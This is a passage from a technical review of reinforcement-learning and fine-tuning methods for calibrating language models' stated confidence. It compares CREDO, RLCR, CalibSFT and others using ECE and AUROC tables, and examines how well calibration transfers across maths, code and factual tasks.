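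### CREDO: confidence from two tokens

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found similar bunching in models trained with RLCR, DCPO and a correctness-only reward, but its diagnosis starts from the randomness of sampling. As with the loss in *ConfTuner*, a model that varies its stated confidence after the same response has a worse expected Brier score than one that always states the average of those values. The Brier reward therefore pushes the model toward one number for each response. This doesn't explain why so many different responses end up with the same number, which the paper observes but doesn't prove. But a model that has settled on one number no longer samples others, which is the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

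Sampling also hides whether the stated confidence should go up or down. If a model says 90% when the target is 40%, it receives a penalty of 0.25, with no indication that 80% would have been better and 100% worse. For a stated confidence q and a target t, the derivative of the squared error, 2(q − t), would show the direction, but the error can't be differentiated through sampled text.

The proposed remedy, CREDO (confidence readout), computes the number instead. After its solution and a written analysis of what could be wrong, the model reaches a position where it must write one of two new tokens, H for high confidence or L for low. The confidence is

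c = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)].

If the model gives H a probability of 0.6 and L a probability of 0.2, its confidence c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, whichever token it writes. Training directly minimizes (c − t)², where t is the mixed target from CalibSFT, now computed from the current group of eight responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the solution and the analysis, with separate rewards.

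This does not remove slow learning entirely. With respect to the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, the gradient is

2(c − t) · c(1 − c),

which is small when c is close to 0 or 1. For a target of 40%, it is 0.126 at a confidence of 70% but only 0.012 at 99%. However, the confidence can move smoothly through every value in between, so the model never has to stumble on the right number by chance.

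CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers. It gives slightly more weight to surprising responses, such as confident mistakes, by multiplying the solution's advantage by

1 + κ(s − s̄),

where s is the distance between confidence and outcome and s̄ is its group average. With κ = 0.25, a wrong answer at 90% confidence, in a group with an average distance of 0.4, gets a weight of 1.125.

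The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs. To isolate the effect of sampling, the researchers also took the models trained to write a number and averaged over the digits they might have written. For example, a model with a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.7 gets 0.82.

| Training | Source of confidence | Maths: ECE | AUROC | Code: ECE | AUROC |
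|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | Written number | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Correctness-only reward | Average over digits | 0.192 | 0.864 | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | Written number | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| RLCR | Average over digits | 0.163 | 0.852 | 0.080 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | Written number | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| DCPO | Average over digits | 0.188 | 0.858 | 0.152 | 0.849 |
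| CREDO | Two tokens | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO had the best calibration in both subjects, although DCPO with averaged digits ranked answers to programming problems equally well. With averaged digits, even the model trained only for correctness ranked answers better than RLCR did with its written numbers. Much of the information needed for ranking was therefore already in the token probabilities and was lost when the model wrote a single number. Averaging did little to improve ECE, because the probabilities were still too high.

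CREDO was also the most accurate, with 75.2% in maths and 60.0% in code, compared with 70.6% and 58.1% for the correctness-only reward. The maths gain is well outside the variation between runs, but the code gain is only about one standard deviation.

#### Which part of CREDO does the work

CREDO changes both the source of the confidence and how that confidence is trained. The next table separates the effects of these two changes, using single runs on maths. The classifier in the last row learns to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right, without affecting how it answers.

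| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Average over digits, trained directly | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Correctness-only reward with a separate classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

Using two tokens without direct training gave poor calibration, as the paper's argument predicts. Training directly on the average over digits gave equally poor calibration and far worse ranking of answers, so having a gradient is not enough. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* attributes this failure to a weaker training signal from the digits. The separate classifier came close to CREDO's calibration in maths, much as Damani and colleagues' classifier rivalled RLCR. It did worse on code, with an ECE of 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052.

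The gain in accuracy is less secure than the gain in calibration. Accuracy in maths was only 72.1% without the extra weight on surprising responses. It was 71.5% with a somewhat smaller weight on the calibration loss and 70.8% with a somewhat larger one, close to the 71.7% that the correctness-only reward reached in the matching run. ECE stayed at or below 0.123 for every positive weight tried on the calibration loss. Omitting the written analysis lowered accuracy to 70.9% but left ECE at 0.096.

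#### Answering only the surest questions

A user who wants only the answers a model is most confident in needs a confidence threshold, and there are few to choose from when the model repeats the same few confidence values. In maths, the RLCR model's confidence allowed 15 different thresholds, compared with 372 for CREDO's. In code, more than half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so no threshold could select just the surest fifth.

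The table shows accuracy when each model answers only its most confident 50% or 80% of questions.

| Training | Maths: top 50% | Top 80% | Code: top 50% | Top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 92.7% | 91.5% | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 60.8% |
| DCPO | 95.8% | 94.1% | 86.3% | 67.9% |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 68.6% |

CREDO's lead over DCPO at 80% coverage in code is within the noise. Part of its lead elsewhere comes from giving more right answers, rather than from better choosing which answers to keep.

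### What each remedy gives up

Both explanations rest on the fact that a reward can teach the model only about numbers it has sampled. They differ on whether sampling has to be removed, and CalibSFT shows that it doesn't. After CalibSFT, the RLCR model's written numbers were as varied as if it had used 49 values equally often, up from seven before.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of digit averaging. It raised the AUROC of their ordinary RLCR model only from 0.824 to 0.836, while starting training from CalibSFT raised it to 0.863. So for RLCR, randomness in the written number seems to matter less than the confidence the model has learned to state.

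The main drawback of CalibSFT is the computation it requires. Sampling 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for 200 steps of RLCR, but the same samples can be reused for several training runs. Sampling 10 responses per question took only 32 GPU-hours and still worked well in the fine-tuning stage.

CREDO needs no such stage, but its responses show only a token for high or low confidence. Computing a percentage requires access to the token probabilities. The method uses token-based confidence, as defined earlier, but trains it to estimate correctness.

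Neither paper tested the other's method. Both trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the same collection, so a rough comparison is possible. On MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2026 AIME, CREDO had the higher AUROC, while RLCR after CalibSFT had the lower ECE. But the training and test settings differed, as did the two papers' results for ordinary RLCR.

### Other changes to what the model reports

CoCA puts the confidence at the start of the response, so a system could pass a difficult question to a stronger model without waiting for a solution. The reward for the confidence, q, is −(q − s)², where s is the share of the group's answers that are right. The answer has its own reward. Like Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 predictor, CoCA cannot rank right answers above wrong ones to the same question. The CoCA runs with CalibSFT appear to have kept the confidence after the answer, so they tested the use of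 s as a target but not the effect of stating the confidence first.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence r in the reasoning and its confidence q in the answer. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

- λ(q − r)² if the answer is right, which discourages high confidence in an answer when the model doubts the reasoning;
- μr² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

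The combined reward is no longer proper. If the two weights are equal and the answer is right with probability p, the best answer confidence is

q = p / [1 + λp(1 − p)],

which is always below p when p is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, an answer with a 70% chance of being right should get 58%. For an overconfident model, this downward pull may happen to help.

In maths, Lee and Lee's version of Qwen3-8B had about the same accuracy as RLCR (66.1% against 66.0%) and a slightly lower ECE (0.15 against 0.16), but a higher AUROC (0.83 against 0.76). A uniform downward pull on confidence cannot explain the better ranking. On Qwen2.5-7B, their version was more accurate than RLCR (56.5% against 54.8%), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.60 against 0.58).

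*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that agreement between its sampled answers becomes a sign of correctness, instead of training it to state a number. One reward favours right answers, and another shapes how often the responses agree in meaning. A language model can judge whether two differently worded answers match. The user has to sample several responses to obtain a confidence. That confidence is still coarse, because with eight samples, the share of the other seven that agree with an answer can take only eight values.

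*Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to several answers per response. On medical cases, where the model listed three possible diagnoses, the calibration reward reduced the ECE for the chance that at least one diagnosis was right from 0.13 to 0.02. Listing several diagnoses made the first one less accurate. It was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time. Its stated confidences in the three should have added up to about 27% on average, but they tended to add up to 100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. Exploration during training did not teach the model to state lower totals, though in principle it could have.

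## Whether learned calibration carries over to new tasks

A developer trains a model on questions with known answers, but users will ask it about other things. Early fine-tuning experiments gave mixed results on new tasks. For example, Kapoor and colleagues' models got better at ranking answers to programming problems, but their calibration on those problems mostly didn't improve.

### Level, ranking and sensitivity to difficulty

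Training can improve a model's stated confidence on a new task in several ways. Its average confidence may move closer to its accuracy. The model may get better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It may also become more sensitive to difficulty, with lower average confidence on hard tasks than on easy ones.

ECE does not distinguish between these. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. It is then trained on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and learns to state 60% for every answer instead. The table shows how it would do on two new tasks.

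| Stated confidence | Hard task (30% right): ECE | Brier score | Easy task (90% right): ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

On the hard task, both measures improve by about half, although the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones or hard tasks from easy ones. This shows on the easy task, where both measures get worse. Many of the datasets used to test transfer are hard for small models, so lower confidence alone can look like successful transfer.

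Wang and colleagues trained versions of RLCR on maths with different ways of stating confidence. One version could write only "low", "medium" or "high", which counted as 25%, 50% and 75%. On eight datasets outside maths, it had a better ECE than a version that could write any whole percentage (0.24 against 0.33), but a worse AUROC (0.64 against 0.69). Capping confidence at 75% prevents the worst overconfidence, however poorly the model separates right answers from wrong ones. On maths, where more of the answers were right, its ECE was the worse of the two.

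AUROC computed separately for each dataset detects such cases, because lowering all confidence by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. One can also compare the model's Brier score with the score from always stating the average accuracy. A model that does worse has learned little of use about the new tasks. Comparing average confidence with accuracy across tasks measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to difficulty.

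### RLCR on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets and their maths models on five. The figures below are averages over those datasets. The classifiers and the probe score answers from the correctness-only model.

| Method | Trained on HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Trained on maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
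| No training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Classifier, log loss | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Probe | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
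| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | – | – | – | – | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had the best ECE, AUROC and Brier score. Its Brier score was 0.21. Stating 56% confidence on every question would have scored 0.25, which neither classifier beat, so RLCR's score reflects more than a lower level of confidence.

Training on maths transferred less well. RLCR's Brier score was 0.28, nearly the same as the better classifier's and worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

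The individual datasets show what the HotpotQA model did and didn't learn. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Correctness-only: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
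| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA, the hardest dataset, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, the easiest. Its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but its average confidence, inferred from its ECE, was only about 15 points higher (roughly 61%, against 46% on SimpleQA). The correctness-only model stated near-certain confidence on every dataset and looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because most of its answers there were right.

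On a SimpleQA question about who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. That is a large improvement, though 25% is still high for a name with so little support. The RLCR model's confidences in rival answers also tend to add up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets, though the correctness-only model's totals are much higher.

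The gains also appeared in two other models trained on HotpotQA. On the six unfamiliar datasets, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.20 after RLCR and 0.48 after correctness-only training, and Qwen3 8B had 0.17 and 0.29. Both models' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better on these datasets (AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71) than on HotpotQA (0.58 for both). AUROC therefore depends heavily on the test questions, and a high value on new tasks doesn't by itself mean that the skill transferred without loss.

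The supervised warm-up on critiques seemed to improve the model's confidence estimates but lower its accuracy. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number between the answer tags. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, close to the 50.9% without a warm-up. But the confidence estimates got worse, with ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.62. Part of the apparent improvement in confidence estimates may therefore have come from the unrelated numbers, which are presumably easy to recognize as wrong answers.

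### From maths to obscure facts

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tests transfer between less similar tasks. The ByteDance group trained its four-billion-parameter model on maths with the RLCR reward, then tested it on SimpleQA, where it answered very few questions correctly. The ECE is again smoothed.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
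|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| RLCR reward, stated | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
| Correctness-only reward, critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4, stated | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5, stated | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

A uniform drop in confidence could not have raised AUROC, so the model did get better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Based on the group's measure of the ratio between confidence in right and wrong answers, the model's stated confidence before training averaged about 94% for right answers and 88% for wrong ones. After training, the averages were about 76% and 50%.

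The trained model's average confidence of 50% on wrong answers is far too high when 94 answers in 100 are wrong. Stating 6% every time would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.05. Stating 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, still better than the trained model's 0.341. A user who accepted every answer for which the model stated at least 50% confidence would have accepted at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

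The model lowered its confidence on the harder task, but not by enough. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 75.5% of the problems and was well calibrated, so its average confidence was about 75%. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 70 points lower, but its average confidence was only about 24 points lower.

The group describes the small model's calibration as on par with Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its ECE was close to Gemini's but clearly worse than Grok's. Gemini is also a weak baseline, because its ECE nearly equals its error rate, which means it stated close to 100% confidence on almost everything. AUROC is a fairer comparison for the small model, which beat both Grok and Gemini on it but not GPT-5.

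The critic's ability to rank answers carried over to factual questions, where it ranked them slightly better than the stated confidence did. But its confidence was far too high, averaging about 70% when only 3% of the answers were right.

### Between maths and programming

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B on either maths or programming and tested each model on both. The table gives ECE, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.418 on code and 0.472 on maths.

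| Method | Tested on code: trained on code | Trained on maths | Tested on maths: trained on maths | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.117 |

CREDO had the lowest ECE in both directions. For all three methods that train confidence, training on code and testing on maths increased ECE only slightly, while training on maths and testing on code roughly doubled it or worse.

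When RLCR was trained on maths and tested on code, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as after training on code, but the level of confidence was much less accurate. AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.815 after training on code, while ECE was three times as high. This is probably because programming was harder for the model. RLCR models solved 82% of held-out problems from the maths training source but only 45% from the programming source, so a model trained on maths probably learns to state high confidence. The maths-trained model's ECE was only 0.054 on HumanEval+, an easy programming test where it got 86% right, but 0.311 on the held-out programming problems, where it got 39% right.

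If this explanation is correct, training on questions the model often fails should transfer better to hard tasks. It would also mean that code-trained models do well on maths partly because they start with lower confidence. That confidence was still too high for the hardest problems. On the 2026 AIME, the code-trained RLCR model got 21% right, but its stated confidence averaged about 53%.

CREDO lost more of its ranking ability than RLCR did. Its AUROC on maths was 0.933 after training on maths and 0.855 after training on code, though the lower score was still the highest of the four methods after training on code.

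The code-trained DCPO model's ECE and Brier score on maths were both 0.205, and the two were also nearly equal on each individual test. This would occur if almost every stated confidence were 0% or 100%, the two values that DCPO's absolute error favours in theory. Such a model's confidence scores wouldn't show users which answers are doubtful, even though its ECE on a new task is respectable compared with the other methods.

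Accuracy transferred too, but less with RLCR. Training on code raised accuracy on maths from 43.9% to 56.4% with the correctness-only reward, 56.0% with CREDO and 51.5% with RLCR. After training on maths, all four methods ended within about a percentage point of each other in accuracy on code.

### Eight datasets outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on reading comprehension, factual questions and reasoning puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning with CalibSFT, before any reinforcement learning, lowered the model's stated confidence and cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255. It also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, which means the confidence scores became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

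AUROC fell most on factual recall, from 0.758 to 0.641 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.643 on PopQA. On reasoning puzzles, which are closer to the training data, it rose from 0.618 to 0.699. Lower confidence also worsened the Brier score where the model was usually right. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with about 80% accuracy, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.333.

The table shows results for reinforcement learning started from the ordinary model and from CalibSFT. The last column is the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight datasets.

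| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 44.0% → 45.7% | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 43.7% → 45.6% | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 43.7% → 45.6% | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| DCPO | 44.0% → 44.8% | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.47 → 0.61 |
| Yang and colleagues | 43.4% → 44.6% | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 | 0.68 → 0.85 |

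Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT more than recovered the lost ranking ability for four of the five methods. The exception was Yang and colleagues' method, which had nearly the lowest ECE and the highest correlation with difficulty after CalibSFT. It had learned which datasets were hard, but its AUROC was below the untrained model's, meaning its confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

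A model can have a low ECE on one new task without being well calibrated on others, as DCPO without CalibSFT shows. On DROP, it got 83% right and had an ECE of 0.023. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it got 25% right and had an ECE of 0.570. Its average confidence was a little above 80% on both, which happened to match its accuracy on DROP. Starting from CalibSFT raised ECE on DROP to 0.136, but it also raised AUROC there from 0.59 to 0.76, meaning that the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

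The correlations rest on just eight datasets, and a correlation can be high even if confidence changes only slightly. With CalibSFT, RLCR's average confidence on WebQuestions fell from about 81% to 61%, still far above its 25% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also argue that CalibSFT does more than lower all confidence. Their results for rank calibration error, which fell from 0.115 to 0.049 for RLCR, can support this, because that measure depends on whether answers with higher confidence are right more often, not on the exact confidence values. They base the argument on a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins, which CalibSFT halves, but lowering all confidence would reduce that too.

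### Medicine and agents

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on trivia questions with free-form answers and tested on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and the medical exam questions of MedQA. They report that calibration generalized to both without further training. The change of format makes this a harder test than a change of subject alone, because a blind guess is much more likely to be right on a multiple-choice question than on a free-form one.

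The same method gave different results when different groups tested it. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, it had a lower ECE than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets and about the same AUROC. Damani and colleagues trained a variant with a Brier reward, which had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57 on their six datasets, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR.

These experiments all use questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. The forecasting models described earlier can search the web, but they were both trained with calibration rewards and tested on forecasting questions. An agent that edits a codebase or makes a booking can fail because a tool returns an error, it misreads the request, or an early mistake ruins every later step. A model trained only on question answering has had no feedback on how often it fails in these ways, so good calibration on new question sets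 is weak evidence that its confidence will be calibrated when it acts as an agent.

### Why reinforcement learning might transfer better

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's calibration carries over to new tasks better than a supervised classifier's. Writing out an analysis may help the model reflect on unfamiliar questions. The model's accuracy changes during training, and having to adjust its confidence to match may make the learned skill more robust. Finally, a single model can use the same internal representations to answer questions and to judge its answers.

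Only the first has had a roughly direct test. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE and Brier score on the six unfamiliar datasets both rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The better classifier had an ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.27, so without the analysis RLCR had no clear lead over supervised training on new tasks. As on HotpotQA, part of the decline may come from removing something the model had always written in training. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the analysis is not enough by itself.

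The evidence on changing accuracy is indirect and conflicting. Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence in one variant, and its answers stayed about as accurate throughout. It transferred worse than RLCR, but it was also much worse at ranking answers on HotpotQA itself, so it had less to transfer. Wang and colleagues' rerun of *Rewarding Doubt* also trained confidence after accuracy, and it transferred at least as well as RLCR.

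Shared representations can't be enough for calibration to carry over to new tasks. The probe uses the answering model's last layer and transferred poorly, although such a simple probe may miss much of what the layer contains. CalibSFT trains one model both to answer and to state its confidence, yet it lost ranking ability on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to the limited generalization of supervised training, but their data suggest another possible cause. If the reasoning in a sampled response expresses certainty and CalibSFT's new confidence number for it is 12%, the model learns to disregard its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning keeps the model's own number with its reasoning and rewards the two together.

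CREDO is also evidence against a simple contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning. It fits its confidence directly to a target, as supervised learning does, but it trains on fresh answers from the current model, and the model states its confidence after writing an analysis trained with reinforcement learning. It had the lowest ECE both when trained on maths and tested on code and when trained on code and tested on maths. This suggests that fresh answers and a trained analysis may matter more than whether the confidence itself is trained with a reward. Separating these factors would require training the same model on the same fresh answers and analyses, once with a supervised loss on the confidence and once with a reward, and comparing the two on new tasks.
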